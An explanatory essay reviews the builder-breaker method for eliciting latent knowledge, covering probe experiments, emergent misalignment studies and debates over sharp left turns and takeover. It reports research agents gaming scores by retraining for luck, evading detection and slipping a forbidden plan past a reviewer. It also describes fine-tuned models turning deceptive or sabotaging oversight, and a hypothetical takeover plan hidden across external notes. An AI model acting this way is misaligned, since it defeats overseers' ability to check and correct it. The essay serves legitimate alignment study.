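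Most of the ELK search is conceptual research in this sense. The breaker's work should be easier to check than the builder's, because a reader has to assess only one failure story. An AI that wrote 100 failure stories, 95 of them nonsense, could still be very useful if people could recognise the other five. But they would have to judge which stories are plausible, and people experienced with the method already disagree about that.

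Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will first automate experimental alignment research, which people can judge more reliably, and that this work will produce better ways to check conceptual research. He sees several ways this could fail. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. An AI secretly seeking power might also do worse research than it could, which would be especially dangerous in a breaker because the AI would have a reason to hide flaws in the plan for controlling it.

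The evidence about AI systems as builders is better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score.

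The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. If a model scored 0.4 on a benchmark before training and 0.7 afterwards, it had closed (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5 of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. This mean is zero if any fraction is zero, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores. In a separate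 test, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

People chose the failures and the benchmarks before the agents started, so the experiment tests building solutions much more than finding problems. No agent had to discover, for example, that a model might deceive its users. Chen and colleagues contrast their tasks with eliciting latent knowledge, where nobody has an objective way to score an answer. They also say their approach is weak on unknown and rare failures, because without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve.

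An AI played a limited breaker's role in the same experiment. After the agents had finished, an automated auditor tested the trained models by inventing new situations that might bring out the failure. For jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, the auditor devised its own way to disguise a harmful request. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. People had already described the failure to the auditor, so its work is closer to breaking a new proposal than to finding an unknown difficulty.

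The agents also found some weaknesses that nobody had asked them to look for. Chen and colleagues judged that 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In 26 cases, an agent retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark while trying to avoid detection, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. Only the retraining succeeded, and none of the best methods they reported came from cheating. This is some evidence that AI systems can find flaws in a scoring procedure without prompting, at least when they can gain from them.

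## Whether the counterexamples describe real models

Teaching people to invent counterexamples would be a waste of time if trained models never behaved as the breaker describes. Christiano and colleagues argued from imagined models, but researchers have since tested whether real language models can give people answers that contradict information the models represent internally.

These experiments can't settle a worst-case question. The breaker's argument and the theorem of Friedl and colleagues show only that training could produce a human simulator, so finding one honest model refutes neither. Finding a dishonest model shows that the failure can happen, but people might have foreseen it without playing the game. Experiments are more useful for measuring how common a failure is, which doesn't matter under the worst-case rule, and for discovering failures that nobody had imagined.

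### Reading answers from inside the model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without human labels. They paired each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no". For each version, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that turns these activations into a probability that the answer is correct.

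The probe's loss depends only on the two probabilities, p for "yes" and q for "no":

loss = (p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if the probe gives one of the answers a probability of 0. Burns and colleagues hoped that few things inside a model other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Across ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe fitted with correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the prompt included wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA therefore seems to have contained information about the correct answers that its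 own answers did not reflect. Those answers followed the bad examples in the prompt rather than human beliefs.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) asked what else would minimise this loss, the same question ARC advises breakers to ask. They proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can minimise it. The feature could be whether a film review is positive, but it could also be whether a character called Alice calls the review positive, even when she is wrong, or whether the text ends with the word "banana".

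| What the probe detects | Probability of "positive" | Probability of "negative" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the review is positive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether Alice calls it positive | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the text ends with "banana" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing (it is always undecided) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (it accepts every statement) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The theorem doesn't determine which of the first three probes a researcher would get, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this experimentally. When they ended each review with either "banana" or "shed" at random, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. When they inserted Alice's opinion instead, the probes predicted her opinion. The activations still contained information about the review itself, so the method picked out the wrong thing even though the model had the right answer.

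This is the closest the early experiments came to the human simulator, since the probe predicted a person's opinion instead of the facts. But the prompt stated Alice's opinion, whereas the human simulator has to infer what someone would believe after seeing the evidence. Farquhar and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by describing Alice's general attitude without giving her answer. On the examples where this attitude applied, almost half the probes fitted with the loss above still predicted her opinion. The researchers expect more sophisticated methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

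In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose knowledge they could check. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". In Bob's arithmetic, for instance, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high. They then fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

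The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one. The best kind of probe scored 0.79. A probe fitted to correct answers on hard questions scored 0.87, and one fitted to Bob's answers scored 0.53, so the best kind recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two. The truth was almost as easy to read from the models' activations in Bob's prompts as in Alice's, so the models clearly represented the correct answers even when their outputs followed an error that the researchers had invented.

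The result is encouraging for the builder, and probes recovered more of the difference in more capable models, but the largest model had 12 billion parameters. Several of the ELK report's counterexamples describe a reporter that is honest until the predictor reaches a certain size, and a rising trend among small models can't show whether such a size exists. Bob's mistakes also followed simple rules, on questions that people can understand, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model's concepts differ from human ones.

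### Models that know more than people

In the ELK problem, the model knows something that people don't. Most experiments only imitate this, because researchers need the right answers to score the results. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a test on a task where the model was better than people and the right answers were available. Five people labelled 100 test examples and 48 training examples, and got 60% of the test examples and 53.8% of the training examples right.

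The researchers then had the model label the training examples without human help. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. With these labels, the model reached 80% accuracy on the test, the same as with correct labels. When they gave the model the people's labels as examples, it performed below its full ability. In this case the model could answer more accurately than its human supervisors, and its answers followed the facts when it wasn't given their labels.

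The same researchers designed a task to make their method fail. They pretended to prefer any poem that mentions the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method failed because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem corresponds to that preference. So the method can find a concept only if it is already prominent in the model. For the SmartVault, "the diamond is safe" would have to be more prominent than "people will think the diamond is safe", and success on other tasks doesn't show whether it is.

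In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something else is more prominent than the truth. They used the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, both much weaker than the leading models of 2026. They compared methods that use no labels with methods that learn from easy labelled examples, such as statements about which of two numbers is larger.

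In one experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. Canavan and colleagues marked one of the two at random in one of three ways:

- When the prompt stated that a character agreed with the marked solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
- When the marked solution had extra punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
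- When it was in the past or future tense, most stayed within 2 points.

The methods had done better on the same problems without the character's opinion, so at least some of the time the model had the information and the methods followed the opinion instead. They still got many answers right, so the opinion biased their answers without fully determining them.

The second experiment used public statements labelled for truth and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, the answers from almost every method matched the political labels better than the truth labels. It is less clear here that the model had the information to answer correctly, because a model of this size may lack the facts needed to check a politician's claim. Political leaning is also different from what people believe about the facts.

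The methods also did poorly when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be in a search for rare misbehaviour. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could pick out malicious sequences of computer commands when at least 99% of the sequences were safe. Only the probe fitted to number comparisons scored above 0.75 on the scale Mallen and colleagues used, and only with the larger model (0.87, compared with 0.67 for the smaller one). In a third test, the methods' confidence was about as high for political values, where there may be no right answer, as for maths.

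Canavan and colleagues tried to fix this by combining many probes and by mixing the two kinds of method. Each sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. They point out that such a failure could go unnoticed in real use, because people would rely on these methods when they have no right answers to check against.

These results are still hard to credit to the builder-breaker game. The ELK report gives a reason to expect that a method meant to find the truth might find someone's opinion instead. But Canavan and colleagues chose political bias and agreement with a character because researchers had already seen both cause trouble in language models. Someone who knew those earlier experiments but had never heard of the breaker could have predicted much of what Canavan and colleagues found.

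### Models trained to keep a secret

Two further studies looked at knowledge that a model won't state. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give. The researchers recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

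*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers gave another AI various tools and measured whether it could guess the secret. The tools that worked best in all three settings involved writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it finish the sentence.

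The researchers trained these models to deny a fact that still guided their actions, so the denials followed neither the facts nor any human belief. The models are therefore a good test of methods for extracting a secret, but a poor test of the breaker's prediction. The human simulator has no secret of this kind to reveal. If someone writes the first half of its answer, it may finish the sentence with what a person would conclude.

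*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives more direct evidence about what a human simulator would need. Its researchers fitted one probe to separate true statements from false ones, and another to separate falsehoods that people in some past era believed from falsehoods those people didn't believe. The two probes pointed in almost unrelated directions in the model's activations. If the probes measure what they seem to, the model keeps track of what people believed separately from what is true, and a reporter could learn to read either. The researchers warn that their truth probe may partly detect how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

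These experiments show that models can contain information their supervisors lack, represent other people's beliefs, and give answers that conflict with the information they contain. These are parts of a human simulator, but none of the experiments shows ordinary training producing a full one.

### A failure that experiments found first

In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

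In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and also produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers instead of giving it wrong answers to copy.

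*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues saw no such effect when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational. Insecure code alone therefore didn't cause the change, and it also mattered whether the user had asked for insecure code.

Experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict this result, according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, say that Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident. Mallen and colleagues had discussed a similar case in 2023. They suggested that a model fine-tuned on partly insecure code might sometimes write insecure code when a prompt resembled the bad examples, but they didn't mention that it might also start giving malicious financial advice.

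Christiano and colleagues didn't find this failure in the ELK search either, though they were looking for something else. They considered wrong labels, but worried that a reporter would learn to copy the mistakes. They didn't ask whether wrong answers on one subject could change a model's behaviour on every other subject.

A breaker could have described emergent misalignment within the rules. A model that writes insecure code and is otherwise helpful fits the training examples, and so does a model that is malicious in general. The builder would then have asked why training should produce the malicious model. In 2021 the breaker would have had no good answer, and the players might have dismissed the story as they dismissed the reporter that says "banana" in 2022. The survey suggests that experts were wrong about what training was likely to produce in this case. But the survey asked for predictions.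 The breaker needs only a plausible possibility, and an expert who failed to predict the result might still have accepted it as one.

Experiments have since answered this question. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour if a penalty keeps it from changing elsewhere. Without the penalty, training favours general misalignment, which reaches a lower loss and is more stable when the model is perturbed. Christiano looks for the same kind of reason when he checks whether gradient descent would find one model more easily than another. The argument therefore fits within the game, but making it required measurements of real models.

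### Predicting it afterwards

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is predictable. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from the average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the prompts that had been closer. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly opposite.

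That is a strong relationship, and the researchers needed only the original model to measure the distances. But they already knew that the effect existed and what kind of answers to look for. Predicting which prompts will bring out a known failure is much easier than thinking of the failure in the first place. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) relies on the same kind of hindsight. It uses an AI to judge training data, partly by whether the data rewards a coherent bad character and a broad disregard for users, rules or truth. Researchers identified those features only after studying the failure.

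Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o's activations for features that became more active after fine-tuning, and found one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that researchers can find the relevant part of the activations before they train any misaligned model.

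Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. After fine-tuning, a model's harmfulness depended on how close a prompt was to the training data, but this wasn't so when they told a model to play an evil character. They also tested a supposed misalignment feature identified in a model trained on insecure code. Removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. A breaker who wants to use emergent misalignment in a new failure story therefore can't yet rely on a settled account of how it works.

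### Whether it is a hard problem

A surprising failure isn't necessarily hard to fix. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. If such a simple remedy always worked, the search for counterexamples would have missed a surprising flaw but not a hard problem.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the remedy. Its researchers also found at first that a few good examples undid the damage almost immediately. They then noticed that the good and bad examples differed in length. After making the lengths similar, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again. They conclude that the effect itself is more fragile than earlier work suggests. Li and colleagues likewise found that rewriting training data from advice into code, or the reverse, while keeping its content, reduced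 misalignment by about half on average.

The size of the effect also varies a great deal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, in 1,344 answers each. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes a model trained on unusual but harmless tastes in art. Of its 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned. The paper compares this with a rate of 4.0% that others had measured after training on insecure code. A rate that low is poor evidence that a model has picked up bad intentions from bad data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single rate can also make a loss of ability look like a change in behaviour.

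Wang and colleagues got a different result with a more realistic kind of bad training. When they trained models that cheated on real programming tasks, they found no broad misalignment, but the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. These narrower failures are closer to the concern in the ELK report, because they make it harder for people to find out what a model has done.

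## Where pessimists say the method stops short

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, but it did so in a laboratory, where they had time to study it. Pessimists expect that the most important failures will also be ones nobody described in advance, and that people won't get a second chance at those. Most of their objections to the builder-breaker game come from this fear. Yudkowsky also objects that breaking plans is not the same as producing one that works.

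### Abilities that don't come from gradient descent

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares sorted alignment research plans by whether they addressed the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities outrun its alignment. He counted about three approaches, all supported by MIRI, that address part of the problem, and one other that might help if it succeeded more than he expected. He put ELK among nine or more plans that either assume the main problem away or hope to avoid it.

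Soares presents his objection as a conversation with an imaginary ELK researcher, and warns that he has probably misunderstood the plan. As he describes it, the reporter detects when the AI begins to contemplate deception, and another system uses this information to train the deception away. He sees two problems with this plan.

An AI's latest abilities might have come from a process that gradient descent doesn't control, much as humans acquired most of their technology through culture while their genes barely changed. In that case, people can't easily use training to correct what has gone wrong.

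The AI's concepts might also change faster than the reporter can follow. Soares imagines someone scanning the brains of mammals as they evolve. This person learns to read the visual system and keeps up well as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and starts to think about abstract mathematics, and the person's tools are suddenly of little use.

If the reporter did keep up, it would have to understand an alien mind. Soares thinks this would take great ability, possibly of a kind that would first appear in an AI that had already taken the sharp left turn. People would then need to keep the reporter honest while its own abilities grew rapidly, which is the problem they started with.

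In a comment under Soares's post, Christiano replied that he read the point about concepts as only a claim that ELK might be unsolvable, with no explanation of why. ARC usually considers one step of gradient descent at a time, assuming that people have a good reporter before the step and asking how they could find a good one after it. Christiano wanted to know what computation the AI would be running after a sharp left turn, and why that computation would still give accurate results in unfamiliar situations. ARC could then check whether the reporter would stay accurate too. When he tried this himself, he found no fatal obstacle.

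He also listed four ways in which an AI might gain abilities without getting them directly from gradient descent.

| Source of new abilities | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| The model searches internally for hypotheses or policies that work well | This is much like aligning gradient descent, but training must also reward the model for aligning its search, and an aligned search must be almost as easy to learn as an unaligned one |
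| Patterns of thought compete inside the model, and the ones that gain influence take over | People could run a deliberate search that is more powerful than this competition, which seems difficult but not clearly impossible |
| The model reasons about how to think better | A model that is aligned so far will try to think in aligned ways |
| The model adopts new algorithms that bring dangers of their own | An aligned model will see this as a problem and try to solve it, as future humans would |

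Christiano thinks some of these problems are real but doesn't think any of them fundamentally changes the task. He is willing to imagine strange failures, and in discussing the second problem he suggests that a large enough network might be catastrophically misaligned before any training, just because patterns of activity compete within a single run. His answers to the last two are less reassuring, because they assume an already aligned model and leave much of the remaining work to it.

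Another commenter made Soares's story more specific by describing how a sharp left turn could happen between two steps of gradient descent. One step adjusts the model slightly. The model then thinks, learns and plans for the equivalent of a billion seconds, about 32 years, before the next step. By then it may be planning with concepts it has invented since the reporter was last trained. ARC's step-by-step approach works best if the model changes little between steps, but in this scenario it changes enormously.

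This is the kind of detail Christiano had asked for, and it is close to the ELK report's unsolved problem of learned optimisers. Soares had therefore found a gap in ARC's plan for ELK. But the players can write the gap down as a test case and work on it, so it doesn't show that the method misses such problems.

A commenter from ARC defended ELK differently, saying it was never meant to deal with the sharp left turn. The commenter argued that even if an AI's abilities grew smoothly, the tasks on which people can currently train it would by default teach it to disempower them, and that ELK is one ingredient of a solution to that problem. A reply pointed out that the sharp left turn still matters for ELK if it stops the reporter's honesty from carrying over from questions people can answer to questions they can't.

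### Whether the sharp left turn has to be likely

Several researchers told Soares they doubted the turn would happen. Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he works on don't address it much, and said this is because he doesn't expect it. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right.

Other commenters disputed the comparison with human evolution. One pointed out that animals can pass very little knowledge through their genes, so humans had to accumulate it elsewhere. Today's language models have no obvious equivalent of this bottleneck. Another, Quintin, argued that evolution influenced human goals only indirectly, by shaping how people learn and what they find rewarding. Each person's goals then developed through experience. He thought that training an AI resembles this individual learning more closely than it resembles evolution. Individual learning has also happened billions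 of times, whereas the human species evolved only once. When predicting what goals an AI would learn, he gave individual human learning about 66% of the weight and evolution about 4%. He expected someone who loves dogs to still want dogs to exist after gaining enormous power.

These are reasonable arguments against being confident in a sharp left turn, but Christiano can't use them to dismiss it. Under ARC's worst-case rule, a breaker needs far less than a 20% chance, or even a 1% chance. He can only object that the story isn't detailed enough, which is a weak objection because he told Shah that he starts from vague stories and fills in the details himself. By that standard, the vagueness of Soares's story is a reason for ARC to work on it, and Christiano's list of four sources suggests ARC already had.

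### Problems that are hard to put into words

In the same thread, John Wentworth raised an objection that applies even to a breaker with plenty of patience and imagination. He accused Christiano of assuming that finding a faithful, concrete version of a problem is not the hard part, and argued that the method automatically fails whenever it is. He expected work on the clear parts of a problem to bring some progress on the unclear parts, but so slowly that it might never solve them.

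Wentworth recommended trying to say exactly what failures that seem intuitively similar across many strategies have in common. Researchers who have noticed this shared bottleneck can mostly ignore plans that don't address it, even before anyone has described it precisely. He compared waiting for a precise description to claiming that nobody knows whether an updated COVID vaccine works until a large clinical trial is over. He also thought that Christiano's method would systematically produce strategies that ignore unknown unknowns, which he called the exact opposite of security mindset.

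Christiano answered that Wentworth had misunderstood what he meant by "concrete". He counted a difficulty as concrete if people could discuss examples of it, show how it defeats particular strategies, and change their minds if it doesn't appear where they expected, even if they couldn't define it formally. He therefore thought that someone who senses a deep problem should be able to find it in a simple case, just as a physicist who is confused about a whole subject can study the simplest phenomenon that confuses them.

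He agreed that a pattern across many failed strategies would be worth naming, but he hadn't seen one that pointed to a sharp left turn. Existing strategies fail for more basic reasons, and nobody could show him a strategy that avoided all the concrete difficulties and still failed in a way that only the phrase "sharp left turn" described.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because if every strategy fails early, players may never meet a difficulty that appears only later, just as you can't test the brakes of a car that won't start. The breaker can partly remedy this by granting that an early step works and looking at what follows, as ARC did when it assumed that AI assistants would be honest. Christiano also says that ARC considers the whole plan and works on the step most likely to fail. But to grant that a step works, the players have to imagine what success would look like, and if they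 get a detail wrong, they could miss the later problem.

Christiano illustrated his position with an imaginary cryptographer, though he admitted that the comparison was unfair to Wentworth. The cryptographer notices that secure messages are vulnerable to an attacker who sits between two people and impersonates each to the other. The cryptographer therefore works on better ways to distribute encryption keys, which would prevent this attack. A sceptic complains that the real difficulty is the risks nobody has thought of. Christiano thinks that people who are good at security spend most of their time on specific risks, and that the sceptic has given the cryptographer nothing to work on.

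A commenter wanted to add a third character, an engineer building a quantum computer for the US National Security Agency. The cryptographer may check every attack an ordinary computer could carry out but never question whether attackers have only ordinary computers. ARC's players could make a similar mistake, because they picture the model's reasoning as inference in a Bayes net in so many of their test cases.

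The history of cryptography gives some support to both sides. Three researchers invented RSA, a widely used encryption method, in 1977. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed on paper that a quantum computer could break it, long before anyone could build one large enough. So a person could discover without an experiment that RSA's security depended on attackers having only classical computers. But this took 17 years, and Shor didn't find his attack by refining known ones. Christiano's method can uncover a failure like this only if one of the players questions an assumption that both would normally take for granted.

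### What Christiano concedes

Christiano wrote that it would count against his method if there were a good argument that plans will fail, but no one could use that argument to tell a concrete story about the failure. He didn't know of any such argument, and said he was very keen to hear candidates.

Such arguments exist in mathematics. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. One of them always succeeds, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could place a stone anywhere, pretend to be moving second, and win by the same method. They can't both win, so the second player has no such method and the first player must have one, though nobody knows what it is on a large board.

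A builder who agrees to move second on such a board will lose to a perfect opponent, and no breaker can describe how the defeat will go. If someone found an equally strong argument about alignment, searching for failure stories would be the wrong response. Soares's comparison with evolution is much weaker. It suggests that something could go wrong but doesn't show that it will.

One participant in the thread thought that Christiano wants concrete problems and finds Soares and Yudkowsky vague about them, while Soares and Yudkowsky want concrete solutions and find other researchers vague about those. Christiano disagreed, because he thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are vague about everything. He expected them to accuse him of being concrete about the parts that don't matter and putting all the difficulty in the parts he leaves vague.

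ARC's later work partly supports that accusation, because ARC proved its theorems about random networks before dealing with the part that made ELK hard. This may be a sensible order, but it also fits Wentworth's prediction that people who insist on clear problems will make progress only on those.

Wentworth rejected the idea that he and Christiano had made different trade-offs. He said his own approach uses strictly more evidence, because it includes intuitions that nobody can state precisely yet. If an intuitive pattern isn't real, he expects people to find out when they try to formalise it. The participant who had suggested the trade-off idea replied that people easily get lost in abstractions, and that concrete examples also help them explain their ideas to others.

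More evidence is better only if people can tell how reliable it is. Christiano's check happens every round, whereas Wentworth's happens at the end, when someone tries to write the pattern down, and a mistaken intuition could misdirect years of work before then. The two approaches are also closer in practice than the argument suggests. In ARC's first rounds, the players found that every kind of label comes from human understanding, a pattern across several strategies that they could use to reject new ones. The difference is that Wentworth would have let them act on it sooner.

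### Breaking plans without building one

Yudkowsky had objected earlier, in the comments on Christiano's essay about his research methodology. Christiano describes an AI that deliberately deceives people and resists correction as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Yudkowsky found this description bizarre because he thought they agreed that such behaviour is the default result of optimising hard for almost any goal. He worried that a newcomer would conclude that a model behaves this way only if somebody adds unusual code to it.

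He also said that a method for avoiding the failure should be concrete enough for an ordinary machine learning engineer to write a skeleton of the program. Nobody could present such a method, and he didn't accept a promise to sketch a research approach later as a substitute.

Another commenter compared AI to bridges. Most possible bridge designs would collapse at once, but anyone could make money by betting that newly finished bridges will stay up, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Yudkowsky answered that this argument relies on someone being able to sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall down, and that alignment researchers couldn't do the equivalent for AI.

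Christiano has the same standard in mind for his own work. In the thread under Soares's post, he wrote that ARC was spending its time writing down specific algorithms for solving ELK and looking for cases where they do the wrong thing. He described the output as actual code. But none of these algorithms has solved ELK, so Yudkowsky's complaint that no one has a plan that works still stands.

The game could still find hard problems without producing good plans, just as a doctor can correctly diagnose a disease that nobody can cure. But the lack of good plans may limit what the breaker discovers, because a breaker who sees only weak plans will mostly learn about their flaws.

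Yudkowsky argues in point 38 of his list that the field can't judge which work is real progress. He expected a billion dollars of extra funding to produce mostly noise. Soares similarly thought that most newcomers choose goals with little connection to the difficult parts of alignment, and he forecast "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that is too hard. A commenter who welcomed Soares's post suspected that the field had made very little progress for years, and thought that alignment experts have to believe their work is good because their salaries and social standing depend on it.

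The builder-breaker game gives researchers a way to recognise failure. If a builder proposes a solution and a breaker describes a dishonest reporter that would score as well as an honest one, other people can check the reasoning without trusting either of them. Many fields have no such check for questions they can't yet test. But no strategy for ELK has survived long enough to show whether researchers would recognise a success. If one did survive, the judges would have to decide whether it was sound or the breakers had missed something.

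Soares thought the research plan avoided the main problem, while Christiano thought it addressed part of it. Their disagreement supports Yudkowsky's view that the field has no agreed test for progress. It also counts against the pessimists' own verdicts, because Soares had no better test than Christiano for deciding which plans miss the hard parts. Soares described his list as a summary of his impressions and didn't offer full arguments for it.

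### Learning without good feedback

In a Slack debate with Christiano in December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the alignment organisation Conjecture gave a reason why the field might be so bad at judging itself. He argued that the central ideas of alignment are large and abstract, and that people are bad at breaking such ideas into manageable parts without plenty of numerical feedback. He saw signs of this in the state of psychology, sociology and philosophy. He argued that people are also bad at creating that feedback and at reaching agreement without it. He therefore expected researchers to be caught out by what he called phase shifts, such as a change in how a model represents what it knows. He thought these shifts were most likely when a model leaves the laboratory, so methods that worked there might stop working.

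Christiano thought that alignment offers much better feedback than this. He was almost certain that researchers could study reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) before it became dangerous, and measure whether their remedies worked. If deceptive AI turned out to be a real problem, he thought it more likely than not that they could study that too. Researchers can also test the assumptions a method depends on. For example, they can check whether people understand the internal workings of a harmless model, or whether a model can tell a test from real use.

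He accepted two limits. Institutions may not react to a failure in a laboratory, because it is less alarming than one in the outside world. Deceptive AI may also never appear in the laboratory, and by its nature it would be hard to study in real use.

When Alfour gave examples of phase shifts, Christiano answered that models constantly change how they represent information. If the dangerous kind of change happens often, he argued, researchers can study it in advance, and if it happens only once, Alfour should be able to say why and when. Alfour replied that the change might come early enough to see but too late to study properly. A breaker working on paper can't settle that question of timing.

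Christiano's first prediction has held up well, since researchers can now experiment on real models that cheat for high scores. Alfour's worry still applies in a narrower form, because researchers can learn from these experiments only about cheating that somebody has noticed.

The two men then played what amounted to a round of the game. Alfour described a planning AI and a supervising AI that helps people to check its plans:

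1. People and the supervisor can judge the effects of a plan up to a day ahead.
2. The planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day.
3. The planner gains the ability to plan years ahead.
4. It proposes a plan that goes wrong much later, and people approve it.

Christiano didn't call the story false, but he said the crucial part was in the third step, which didn't explain how the planner gained its new ability or why the supervisor didn't gain it too. In the simplest version of his proposal, the supervisor is an extra output on the planner's network, just as the reporter is an extra output on the predictor's, and it learns from the same data. Alfour suggested that the planner might look up techniques on the internet and try ten before finding one that works. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the same results and could use the same technique to understand the planner's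 proposals.

Christiano won this exchange by the rules of the game. Alfour then changed the story so that the dangerous reasoning takes place outside the network. As the AI uses more tools and leaves more information in its surroundings, it becomes part of a larger system, and that system may start to pursue something nobody intended. Christiano suspected that this only moved the problem. If an AI is hard to align because it will build another AI that is hard to align, somebody still has to explain why the second one is hard. He also compared the concern to people worrying, before writing was invented, that it would change human values. Those people would have had a long time to deal with the problem, he argued, and AI systems should get better at solving such problems about as fast as they create them.

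But Christiano and Alfour agreed that a model that can write things down, even with the equivalent of pencil and paper, can reason in ways that are different in kind from anything that happens inside the model. Such a system could deliberately disempower everyone without the model ever representing that fact internally, which matters a great deal for ELK. Christiano also broadly agreed that human feedback, adversarial training and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) don't help with risks of this kind.

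For example, a model might read one page of notes at a time, make a small change and pass the page on. Each change would look like routine bookkeeping, and the plan to take over would exist only in the thousands of pages together. A perfectly honest reporter attached to the model would correctly answer that it knows of no such plan.

Under ARC's rules, this is not a counterexample, because the model isn't failing to report anything it knows. A builder could reply that the reporter should read the notes as well as the network, which would turn the whole system into one large predictor. That seems like the right repair, but people would have to know where all the notes are, and Alfour had warned that an AI might start storing information somewhere nobody has noticed. His story is easy to describe, so it isn't evidence that important failures are impossible to describe, but it does show that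 players can exclude an important failure by how they define what they are looking for.

### Failures that nobody describes

All these disputes arise because the search covers only failures that somebody can describe. Christiano thinks those include nearly all the failures that matter, or at least enough to make the search worthwhile. Soares, Wentworth and Alfour think the most dangerous failures are probably ones that nobody can describe.

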